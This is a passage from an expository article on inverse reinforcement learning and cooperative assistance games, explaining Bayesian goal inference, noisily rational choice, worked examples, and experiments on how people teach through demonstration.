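# Pragmatic and Cooperative Inference of Human Goals in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

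## Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. Given a record of what a person did, an IRL method assumes that she was pursuing a goal and searches for the one that best explains her actions. Most IRL methods assume that she was acting alone and would have done the same if nobody had been watching. Since the mid-2010s, a second line of research has treated her as a partner who knows that a machine is learning from her and may choose her actions to help it. The two approaches share most of their mathematics but make different assumptions about why she acted as she did.

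The motive for both is that people are bad at writing down their goals. If a vacuum robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, its best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes this example from a standard textbook. For many everyday tasks, such as scrambling an egg, it is unclear what reward would be suitable, but a demonstration is easier to obtain.

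Stuart Russell posed the problem under its present name in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms two years later in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Control theorists had worked on much the same problem since the 1960s. Economists also use nearly identical mathematics to estimate preferences from sequences of choices, as Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

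### Rewards, policies and action values

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state and action, high for what the person wants and negative for what she wants to avoid. In this literature a goal is a reward function, so the word covers both a single target, such as a cup of coffee, and a trade-off, such as one between arriving early and keeping off the flower beds. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

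The quantity that matters most for inference is the action value, Q*(s, a). This is the total discounted reward a person can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, V*(s′) is the value of the best action there, and E is the average over the states that might come next.

Action values explain why people take steps that bring no immediate reward. For example, suppose a woman in a corridor is two steps from a coffee machine, a cup is worth 10 points to her, and γ = 0.9. A step towards the machine brings no reward now, but the coffee can follow two moves later, so the step is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. A step the other way delays the coffee by two more moves and is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, about 6.6. An observer who sees her step towards the machine has some evidence that she wants coffee, because the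 step has a high value if she does.

### Bayes' rule applied to behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a known reward function. IRL infers the reward function from behaviour, and more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. If every state has zero reward, every policy is optimal, so the all-zero reward function fits any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a less trivial example in which an agent's best action in one state leads, by chance, back to that state or to one of two others. A high reward in any one of the three states would reasonably explain the agent's policy.

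More data of the same kind does not remove the problem. For any function h of the state, adding the discounted expected value of h in the next state to the reward and subtracting the value of h in the present state gives a different reward function that produces exactly the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that the difference matters once the environment changes, because reward functions that fitted equally well before can then lead to different actions.

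Early algorithms broke the tie with a rule, for instance by choosing the reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour beats its rivals by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping all the candidates and giving each a probability. The robot starts with a prior, P(R), which says how plausible each reward function is before any observation. When it sees the person take action a in state s, it applies Bayes' rule:

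P(R | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, R) × P(R)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the action. P(a | s, R) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with goal R would take action a in state s. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the posterior, the robot multiplies the likelihood by the prior for each candidate goal, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. If she acts several times, the robot multiplies the likelihoods of her actions together. The robot's "belief" is the resulting probability distribution over goals.

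The prior can express background knowledge, such as the expectation that most states in a planning problem matter little. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, given a complete and optimal policy, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the most probable reward function under one particular prior of that sort. The algorithm's tie-breaking rule therefore already contained a prior. They also proved that a robot that will learn nothing more should average the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and follow the policy that is best for that average.

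### Noisily rational choice

The remaining ingredient is the likelihood. A model in which people always take the best action gives every slip a probability of zero, so one mistake by the person could rule out her true goal for good. The standard remedy is noisily rational choice, or Boltzmann choice:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

The sum is over all actions a′ available in state s. Better actions are more likely, so serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

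The parameter β sets how strongly value governs choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random, so her behaviour carries no information about what she wants. In the corridor, with only two steps to choose between, she steps towards the coffee with a probability of 82 per cent at β = 1 and 99 per cent at β = 3. As β grows without limit, she always takes the best action and splits evenly between ties. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) includes a proof that such an agent's expected reward never falls as β rises, which partly justifies the common name "rationality parameter". But β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices can determine only the product of β and the reward scale.

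The formula has a long history outside robotics. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. The exponential form follows from a version of that assumption. The formula is also the usual model of how people make the comparisons used to train language models, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains. Its best-known failure is that it gives too much probability to groups of near-duplicate options. Pitis imagines a choice among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another, so that only two are distinct in substance. The formula gives each of the eleven the same probability, and the paraphrases together receive about 91 per cent.

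Bayesian IRL also requires a lot of computation. The robot needs action values for every goal it considers to calculate the likelihood, and it must solve a planning problem to get each set. For years this limited Bayesian IRL to small problems, while the systems used on real roads mostly estimated a single best-fitting reward function. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the planning by learning a distribution over action values directly and then deriving the rewards from it, which is easier than computing action values from rewards. It is the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels.

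### A person, a robot and a lawn

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses an example small enough to work through by hand. A robot knows that walking on the pavement is always acceptable, and has to learn whether walking on the grass is too. It watches a person walk to her destination, which she can reach by either route.

Suppose she is a literal human, meaning she pursues her goal without regard to what an observer will infer. If she may use the grass, the two routes are equally good and she takes each with probability 1/2. If she may not, she always takes the pavement. Noisily rational choice with a very high β gives these probabilities, because the routes are tied in the first case and the pavement is clearly better in the second.

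If the robot starts with an even prior and she takes the pavement, likelihood times prior is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for "grass allowed" and 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 for "grass forbidden". The total is 3/4, so the probability that grass is allowed falls from 1/2 to (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3.

A literal robot, which interprets actions as if the human were literal, reaches this conclusion. The walk is only weak evidence that the grass is off limits, because someone free to use it would have taken the pavement half the time anyway. If she chooses afresh each day, a second trip along the pavement lowers the probability that she is free to use the grass to 1/5, and a third lowers it to 1/9. A single walk across the grass would have shown that she is free to use it.

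Even a shift from 1/2 to 1/3 in the probability that walking on the grass is allowed can change what the robot does. Suppose that on a later errand a short cut over the lawn gains the person 3 points, and damage to forbidden grass loses her 5. Before the observation, the short cut's expected value is 3 − 5/2 = 1/2, so the robot should take it. Afterwards it is 3 − 10/3 = −1/3, so the robot should go round.

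The answer also depends on the details of the likelihood. If β is lower, so that the person strays onto forbidden grass 12 per cent of the time, the probability that grass is allowed is 36 per cent after a trip along the pavement, and 81 per cent instead of certainty after a trip across the grass. The robot's designer could also list the left and right sides of the pavement as separate routes. By the formula, a person who may use the grass then takes one of the two pavement routes with probability 2/3, so the probability that grass is allowed after a pavement trip rises from 1/3 to 2/5, even though nothing about her has changed. This is the near-duplicate problem again, and it shows that the inference comes much more from the model of the human than from the single walk.

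### When the person knows about the robot

All these variations assume, as Ramachandran and Amir state explicitly, that the person is trying to maximise her own reward and that her policy does not change with time or with anything she has seen. She acts the same whether or not a robot is present. Later researchers have built better models of people who are uncertain or make systematic mistakes, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that these models also assume a policy that is fixed over time.

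Now suppose the walker knows that the robot is watching and wants it to learn whether she may use the grass. If she may, crossing it is no extra trouble and would show the robot that it is allowed, so it is no longer plausible that she chooses her route at random. The likelihood of 1/2 looks wrong, and so does the posterior of 1/3 that depends on it. What should the robot conclude if she takes the pavement? And what if it assumes that she is trying to teach it when she is only walking home?

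A signal is an action whose choice depends on its expected effect on an observer's belief. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), a cook teaching a complete beginner to prepare chicken makes sure the beginner sees her wash her hands thoroughly after touching the raw meat. She would presumably wash them anyway, but she does it thoroughly and in view because of what the beginner will learn.

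A cue is behaviour that is informative about a goal but would have been the same with no observer. A man who walks to the coffee machine at seven every morning reveals what he wants without trying to tell anybody. Standard IRL treats all behaviour as cues. But a walk along the pavement could be a cue or a deliberate signal, and the robot cannot tell which from the walk alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that the model should include the observer. They found two flaws in the obvious plan for a helpful robot, which is to watch people, learn their reward function by IRL and then act on it. The first is that the robot adopts the inferred reward function as its own. A robot that observes people in the morning will correctly infer that they want coffee, but it will then try to get coffee for itself. The designer can easily fix this by giving the robot a single fixed objective, to maximise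 the human's reward, which it pursues better as it learns what that reward is.

The other flaw in IRL, which is harder to fix, is that it assumes the person does her task efficiently, and efficient behaviour often teaches the robot little. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee while the robot watches never shows it where the backup supplies are, or what to do if the pot has stood too long on the heating plate. She might want to stop and explain, and the robot might need to ask what the button with the steam symbol is for, but standard IRL allows neither. Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning therefore recasts the problem as a game between human and robot.

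## The assistance game, in which the human is a player

The game has two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Many later researchers call it an assistance game.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which a person and a robot cook together from bread, meat and tomatoes. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but cannot tell the robot which. At every step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the meal the person wants, and 0 otherwise.

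### The elements of the game

Formally, the game is a tuple:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of world states, which both players can see. In the kitchen, a state is the amount of each ingredient prepared so far.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot. The two sets can differ, since a robot may be able to do things that a person cannot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
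- Θ is the set of possible goals. One of them, θ, is the human's actual goal. It stays the same throughout the game and only she observes it.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, a single number that goes to both players.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability of each combination of starting state and goal. Both players know it.
- γ is the discount factor, as before.

The game begins with a first state and a goal θ drawn from P₀, and the human learns θ. At each step after that, both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. They then receive the reward and see each other's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a turn-taking version, in which the robot sees the human's action before choosing its own.

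Each player's policy may depend on all the states and actions so far, and the human's may also depend on θ. The robot does not observe rewards, so it cannot infer θ from them. The value of a pair of policies is the discounted reward it earns, averaged over the starting states and goals in P₀. Because the players share the reward, they agree about which pair is best.

The common prior is an important assumption because it lets the human work out what the robot believes. It is also a strong one, since few people know what a machine believes about them when they first meet it.

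Economists study a related difficulty as the principal–agent problem, in which an employer looks for incentives that will make an employee do what the employer wants. Unlike the employee, the robot in an assistance game has no desires of its own, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the whole difficulty to its uncertainty about the correct reward function. If anybody could write that function down, a designer could program it into the robot, and the robot would not need to infer it.

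### The human as part of the environment

The shared reward predates 2016. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, had already described an assistant that sees a person's actions but not her goal, and tries to maximise reward from her point of view. Their model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, has states, two sets of actions, a set of goals and a reward function, much like the assistance game. Unlike the assistance game, it also includes a fixed policy for the person, π, which depends only on the current state and her goal.

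The policy π need not be a good one, but it can depend on the assistant's earlier actions and current beliefs only through the state of the world. Fern and colleagues explicitly assume that the person is "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant". To the assistant, she is therefore part of the environment. The assistant can learn about her goal by watching her, but she doesn't choose what to show it, because π fixes her behaviour in advance.

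In the kitchen example, suppose the robot starts by preparing bread, which both recipes need. An oblivious person may begin with meat whether she wants soup or a sandwich, because both need meat and the order makes no difference to someone cooking alone. The robot then has to guess which meal she wants, and it may waste food or time. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that she could prevent this by always beginning with bread when she wants a sandwich and with tomatoes when she wants soup. The pair would then finish the right meal in two rounds instead of a possible three. She can adopt this habit in the assistance game, where her policy is chosen along with the robot's, but not in the hidden-goal model.

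The simpler model has practical advantages because, with the human's policy π fixed, only the assistant has a decision problem, and it can estimate π from experience. Fern and colleagues tested their approach on people in two game-like environments and on a tool that predicts which computer folder a user is looking for, and it saved users substantial effort. They wrote that dropping the assumption of an oblivious person would be interesting, provided the problem stayed tractable.

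### Why the human teaches and the robot learns

Nothing in the definition of the assistance game mentions teaching or learning. Both follow from the shared reward, by ordinary cost and benefit.

The human's action brings some reward now and changes the state of the world, and a literal human counts only those two effects. But the robot also sees the action and updates its belief about the reward, which affects what it does later and so how much reward she gets. Suppose an action brings her c points less now than the best she could do, but improves the robot's next action by g points. She should take it whenever γg is greater than c, where γ is the discount factor. The robot has a matching reason to watch her, and even to put effort into finding out more, because it can earn more of the shared reward once it knows what that reward is.

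In the lawn example, c is zero, so someone who may use the grass should cross it to save the robot needless detours later. More generally, actions earn reward and also carry information, and these two roles often conflict. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a "dual role" for actions.

In older research on optimal teaching, the teacher's objective is for the learner to learn efficiently. One method picks the examples that most reduce the learner's uncertainty about a reward function. A teacher with that objective would continue until the learner was certain of everything. The human in an assistance game, by contrast, has no reason to correct a mistaken belief that will never affect what the robot does, and she stops teaching when another lesson would lose more reward than it would gain.

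In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) produced this kind of behaviour through training alone. They trained artificial agents together, only one of which knew the current task. Without demonstrations, the agents learned to share information, seek it and answer questions. The trained learner could then work with a human user, and the pair did significantly better than a person working alone.

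### One planner for two players

Finding the best pair of policies looks very hard. The human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, which depends on how the robot expects her to act. In general, when players have private observations, each must track the others' beliefs, including their beliefs about everyone else. Solving such problems can take doubly exponential time.

Control theorists can simplify problems like this by imagining a coordinator who sees only the information that all the players share (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012, *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*). Because the right action for a player may depend on private information, the coordinator gives each player a prescription instead of a single action. The prescription lists an action for every private observation the player might have.

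Their smallest example has two controllers. Both see a common signal, each also sees a private signal, and each makes a yes-or-no choice. Every signal is 0 or 1. Each controller has 16 possible strategies, so there are 256 pairs. The coordinator can treat each value of the common signal separately. For each value, each controller has four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs, so the coordinator compares 32 pairs in all.

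The method suits the assistance game especially well because there is only one private fact, θ, and the human learns it once, at the start. At each step the coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a decision rule δ for the human. The rule lists one action for each possible goal, for instance "tomatoes if soup, bread if sandwich". She looks up her own goal in the rule and acts. The coordinator sees her action and updates its belief b:

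b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) if δ(θ) = aᴴ, and b′(θ) = 0 otherwise

This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of either one or zero. It rules out every goal for which δ lists a different action and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which a single agent cannot see part of the state. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| possible hidden states, and the coordinator does not need to remember separate histories for each player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for any pair of policies in the game, some coordinator policy earns the same reward. Conversely, the two players can carry out any coordinator policy. The coordinator uses only information that both players have, so each player can work out what the coordinator would do and carry out its own part.

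Earlier work had shown that an agent in a POMDP can act optimally on its belief alone. So the assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ. The human's action depends on those and on θ itself. The belief is called a "sufficient statistic" because once the robot has it, the rest of the history doesn't help it choose an action. The human can also track the belief, because she knows the prior and has seen everything the robot has seen.

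The update uses her whole decision rule, including the actions she would have taken if she had wanted something else. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this dependence a distinctive feature of assistance games. In the kitchen, starting with bread is evidence that she wants a sandwich only because she would have started with tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

The drawback of the reduction is the number of decision rules. With four actions and two recipes there are 4² = 16 rules, and since the robot also has four actions, the coordinator has 64 options at every step. With ten recipes it has over four million. Malik and colleagues avoided searching through all these rules. Because the human knows the full state, including θ, their algorithm can take a particular plan for the robot, calculate her best action for each goal directly, and ignore the other rules. In tests that Hadfield-Menell reports,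 with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the modified one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory.

Exact methods still cannot solve large games. Fern and colleagues proved that their problem is PSPACE-complete even with the human's policy fixed and a world that responds deterministically, so probably no efficient algorithm can solve every case. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied a repeated game in which each round consists of one human action and one response. They proved that, even if a single planner chooses both policies, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the reward that the best pair of policies would get, unless two classes of problems that are widely believed to differ are the same.

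The largest assistance game so far avoids the difficulty by going back to a fixed model of the human. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. They first modelled how people build and then trained the assistant as a best response to that model. With the assistant, the simulated human completed 80 per cent of the house instead of 71 per cent and needed 158 building actions instead of 200. In their model, the human's action depends only on the state and her goal. They cite the 2016 paper for this assumption, but the result there also lets her action depend on the robot's belief, which she needs in order to adjust what she shows the robot to what it has already learned.

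The reduction also assumes that the human and robot can coordinate perfectly on the best pair of policies before the human learns θ. A designer can program the robot to follow its policy, but not the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality", although they suggest that the solution could help train people to be better teachers. There can also be several best pairs that give the same action opposite meanings, so a human following one would badly mislead a robot following another. The coordinator's solution is therefore best understood as an upper limit on what the two could achieve. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop the advance agreement and let the two learn separately over many rounds.

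### Paperclips and staples

In standard IRL, the robot expects the human to act as if she were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game with only two moves to work out whether a human who knows this should act that way.

The human wants office supplies. Her goal θ is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely beforehand. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She moves first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, which ends the game. This game is an example of apprenticeship learning, in which the human demonstrates and the robot then acts on its own.

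The analysis starts with the robot's move. The robot will learn nothing more, so by Ramachandran and Amir's result it should act as though θ were equal to m, the average of θ under its belief. Ninety staples are then worth 90(1 − m), ninety paperclips are worth 90m, and fifty of each are worth 50 whatever m is. The mixed batch is best when m lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

Suppose instead that the human acts as an expert, here meaning a literal human who makes no mistakes. Two staples give her a reward of 2(1 − θ), two paperclips give 2θ, and one of each gives 1. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. One of each is as good as the alternatives only when θ is exactly 0.5, and the example assumes that she chooses it then.

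If she makes two staples, a robot that expects this rule infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The average is 0.25, which makes ninety staples worth 67.5, so the robot makes ninety staples. By the same reasoning, it makes ninety paperclips if she makes two paperclips. If she makes one of each, it infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes fifty of each, worth 50 in total, because either of the other batches would be worth only 45.

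These conclusions depend on the rule the robot expects her to follow. If it expected her to make two staples only when θ was below 1/3, its mean estimate of θ after seeing two staples would be 1/6.

The human can work all this out, so she is really choosing between three totals:

| She makes | The robot then makes | Worth to her in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51θ + 51(1 − θ) = 51 |
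| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). It is better than making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). Between those limits she should make one of each, whereas an expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

If θ = 0.49 and she acts as an expert, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot follows with ninety more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth only 1, but the robot's batch is worth 50. Her own work loses 0.02 points in value, while the robot's gains 4.1.

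"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that expert demonstration is not always the human's best response to a robot that expects it. If πᴱ is the expert's policy and br(π) is the best response to π, then br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ in some games. Standard IRL and the behaviour it assumes therefore need not form an equilibrium. A human who understands the robot may have reason to depart from that behaviour to help the robot learn her goals.

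Her new rule is part of an equilibrium. If the robot learns that she now makes one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, its average for θ is still 0.5 after seeing one of each and falls from 0.25 to about 0.22 after seeing two staples. The robot's best batches stay the same, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

The gain in this example is small because the two rules differ for only 11 per cent of goals. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert's rule earns 69 points and the new rule about 69.3. The example was built to settle a question of principle. In other tasks, the gain depends on how much the robot's later work is worth and how little the robot would have learned from an efficient demonstration.

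### Demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the gain in a larger task with simulated humans. A robot moves around a grid where some areas are worth more than others. In the first half of the game, the human steers the robot, starting from the middle of the map, while it learns. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and collects as much reward as it can on its own.

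The reward at each square is a weighted sum of features, each of which measures how close the square is to a particular point on the map. Both players know where the points are, but only the human knows the weights, which can be positive or negative. The robot estimates the weights with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that fits them so that each feature's expected total along a path matches its total in the demonstration.

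Calculating the human's exact best response would have taken too long, so the researchers used an approximation. The simulated human chooses the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the path, and φ(τ)·θ is the reward she collects on it. The list φ_θ holds the totals the robot would expect, on average, from someone with her weights. The second term penalises paths that would mislead the robot about her weights, and η sets how much she cares about avoiding this compared with her own reward. When η = 0, she maximises only her own reward, as an expert does.

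On a map with two valuable areas, the expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where the best spot is. The instructive demonstrator visits both, which gives the robot a much more accurate estimate of the whole map.

The researchers randomly drew 500 sets of weights for maps with three features and for maps with ten, and tried both kinds of demonstration on each. They mainly measured regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. According to Hadfield-Menell's thesis, instructive demonstrations cut regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with three features and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten.

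With ten features, the distance between the estimated and true rewards fell much less, from 15.3 to 13.3. The robot still had many of the numbers wrong, but its mistakes had less effect on where it went. This fits the idea that teaching is a by-product of the shared reward, since the human gains nothing from accuracy that does not improve the robot's behaviour.

The robot used the same IRL method throughout, which did not account for the possibility that the simulated human was teaching, so the whole improvement came from her demonstrations. Unlike a real user, she knew the robot's learning method and could calculate what it would expect from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still advise designers to expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach, and experiments on how people show a task to someone else support that expectation.

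A follow-up experiment varied λ, the parameter in maximum-entropy IRL that sets how efficient the robot expects the human to be. It plays the same role as β in noisily rational choice. Regret after instructive demonstrations was lowest at intermediate values of λ. At λ = 0, the robot learns nothing from the human's path. At very high values, it expects only perfect paths, and many different sets of weights have the same perfect path, so she cannot show which set is hers. A robot that expects some noise considers a wider range of paths possible, and she can use the differences between them to show it what she wants.

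## Actions chosen to teach

Unlike the simulated demonstrator on the grid, real people can only roughly predict what an observer will infer from their actions. Since 2016, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to find out whether and how people teach through their behaviour anyway.

### Doing, showing and pure teaching

A father in a hurry ties his shoes quickly. When he shows his daughter how to tie hers, he slows down, exaggerates the loops and pauses at the difficult step, but he still wants the shoe tied at the end. Someone recording a lesson on knots might tie and untie the same lace ten times without ever wearing the shoe.

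The father teaching his daughter is acting pedagogically. He weighs what each action will teach her against what it does for the task. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, put this into a formula. The demonstrator plans as though each step earned her

R_show = R + κ[b′(θ) − b(θ)]

R is the ordinary reward for the step. The probability that the observer assigns to her true goal is b(θ) before the step and b′(θ) after it. The weight κ sets how many points a gain in that probability is worth to her. If κ = 10, a step that raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 is worth 2.5 points, so she would give up two points of reward to take that step, but not three.

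When κ = 0, she is an expert, as in the paperclip example. When κ is so large that R hardly matters, she is purely teaching, like the person recording the lesson. Pedagogic action covers the range in between. She has nothing to gain from misleading the observer and correcting him later, because the loss from misleading him cancels the gain from correcting him.

The formula uses the belief of a literal observer, who assumes that the human is acting alone. Milli and Dragan likewise define the pedagogic human as someone who teaches a literal robot. They require her only to do at least as well with that robot as a literal human would, because requiring the best possible demonstration would be unrealistic.

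In an assistance game, the human values a more accurate belief only for the later reward it brings, but the formula gives accuracy a fixed weight. The fixed weight makes planning easier, but it also rewards the human for teaching things that the observer will never use.

### From doing to showing in three steps

The model in "Showing versus Doing" is older and simpler. Ho and colleagues borrowed its central idea from research on how people teach concepts by example. Suppose a teacher wants to convey the concept "even numbers" with three examples. If she draws them at random, with repeats allowed, she is as likely to get 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably think the concept is "the number 2".

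Suppose there are 101 even numbers to draw from, and the learner considers only the concepts "even numbers" and "the number 2", which he thinks equally likely. Under "even numbers", the sequences 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 each have a probability of 1/101³, or about one in a million. Under "the number 2", the first is certain and the second impossible. Both sequences are correct examples of even numbers, but the learner gives "even numbers" a probability of about one in a million after seeing the first, and is sure of it after seeing the second.

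A path to a goal can be ambiguous in the same way. A person stands in the middle of the bottom row of a grid three squares wide and two high. Her goal could be X, in the top left corner, or Y, in the top right. If she wants X, she can reach it in two moves by going left and then up, or up and then left.

The model first gives the probability of a path j for someone who is only doing the task. This is the noisily rational probability of each action, multiplied along the path:

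P_doing(j | R) = Π P(aₜ | sₜ, R)

Next comes the observer, who takes her to be doing the task and applies Bayes' rule:

P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) P(R)

Finally, someone who is showing the task chooses a path according to what that observer would infer from it:

P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α

The sum is over all the paths she considers. At α = 0, she picks a path at random. At α = 1, she picks each path in proportion to the probability the observer would assign to her true goal after seeing it. As α grows, she picks the most informative path more and more consistently.

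The table gives a worked example with made-up probabilities for doing the task. The probabilities include the chance of mistakes. A person who wants Y is more likely to enter X by mistake through the middle square than by starting in the wrong direction.

| Path | Doing, goal X | Doing, goal Y | Observer's probability of X | Showing X, α = 1 | Showing X, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up (to X) | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
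| Up, then left (to X) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Up, then right (to Y) | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Right, then up (to Y) | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Someone doing the task is indifferent between the two routes to X, but someone demonstrating it prefers to go left first, because a person who wanted Y would rarely do that. Ho and colleagues proved that this preference holds whatever the particular numbers, as long as people who want X take the outer route at least as often as the inner one and people who want Y take the outer route less often than the inner one.

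At α = 1, the table also has the odd result that a person showing X ends up at Y nine per cent of the time. This happens because the third formula leaves out the reward she collects, so the model describes someone who acts almost entirely to teach. The task affects only which paths she considers, since the model excludes very long paths and any that a person doing the task would almost never take. If the penalty for extra steps is small, the model also predicts that she will loop back through moves that reveal little in order to repeat a revealing one.

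### Showing a goal, and showing what is safe

In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and had usable data from 59. Each participant moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told one group where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. They asked the other group to show a partner where the reward was, and said the bonus would depend on how well the partner did after seeing their moves. Reaching the goal reveals its location, so the second group had no obvious need to do more than go there.

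A participant whose goal was in the upper right could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going up first is more informative, because going right first looks like heading for the lower-right goal for most of the way. A second goal allowed a similar choice, and each goal came up three times. The showing group took the more informative path an average of 1.82 times out of three (61%), compared with 1.05 (35%) for the doing group. So people who were trying to teach still often missed the more informative path.

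For the goal in the lower right, the model predicted no difference between the groups, but people in the showing group tended to swerve. On average, they changed direction more than once on 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for the doing group. Ho and colleagues suggest they may have wanted to be seen heading straight for the goal at the end.

The second experiment, with usable data from 58 participants, concerned knowledge an observer could use on a different map. The goal was worth 10 points and white tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or subtract two points when stepped on, which makes eight possible reward functions. Everyone first practised finding out which colours were safe and then using that knowledge on a new grid. The researchers then told them which colours were safe in each round. The showing group also learned that a partner would watch them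 and then play on another grid, and that the partner's points would be added to their own bonus.

The doing group took efficient routes. The showing group made detours across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the doing group. After first stepping on a coloured tile, the showing group made 87 per cent of their visits to coloured tiles, compared with 82 per cent for the doing group. A model of ordinary planning fitted the showing group's behaviour worse than the showing model did, even when the researchers let the planning model act more randomly, so carelessness alone does not explain the detours.

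The two groups did not differ detectably in the points they won. Safe tiles and extra steps carried no penalty, so people could take detours without losing points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people teach when they lose nothing by it, but it does not measure how much they would give up to teach.

Ho and colleagues also gave the paths to a standard algorithm, maximum-likelihood IRL, which adjusts the reward weights until the observed path is as probable as possible. Overall, its estimates were closer to the true weights when it learned from showing than from doing, both for the participants' paths and for paths that the models generated. The algorithm made no allowance for teaching, as in the grid simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but here the teachers included real people who had not studied the algorithm. Milli and Dragan later used the same demonstrations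 to compare robots that interpret them in different ways.

### Planning to change a belief

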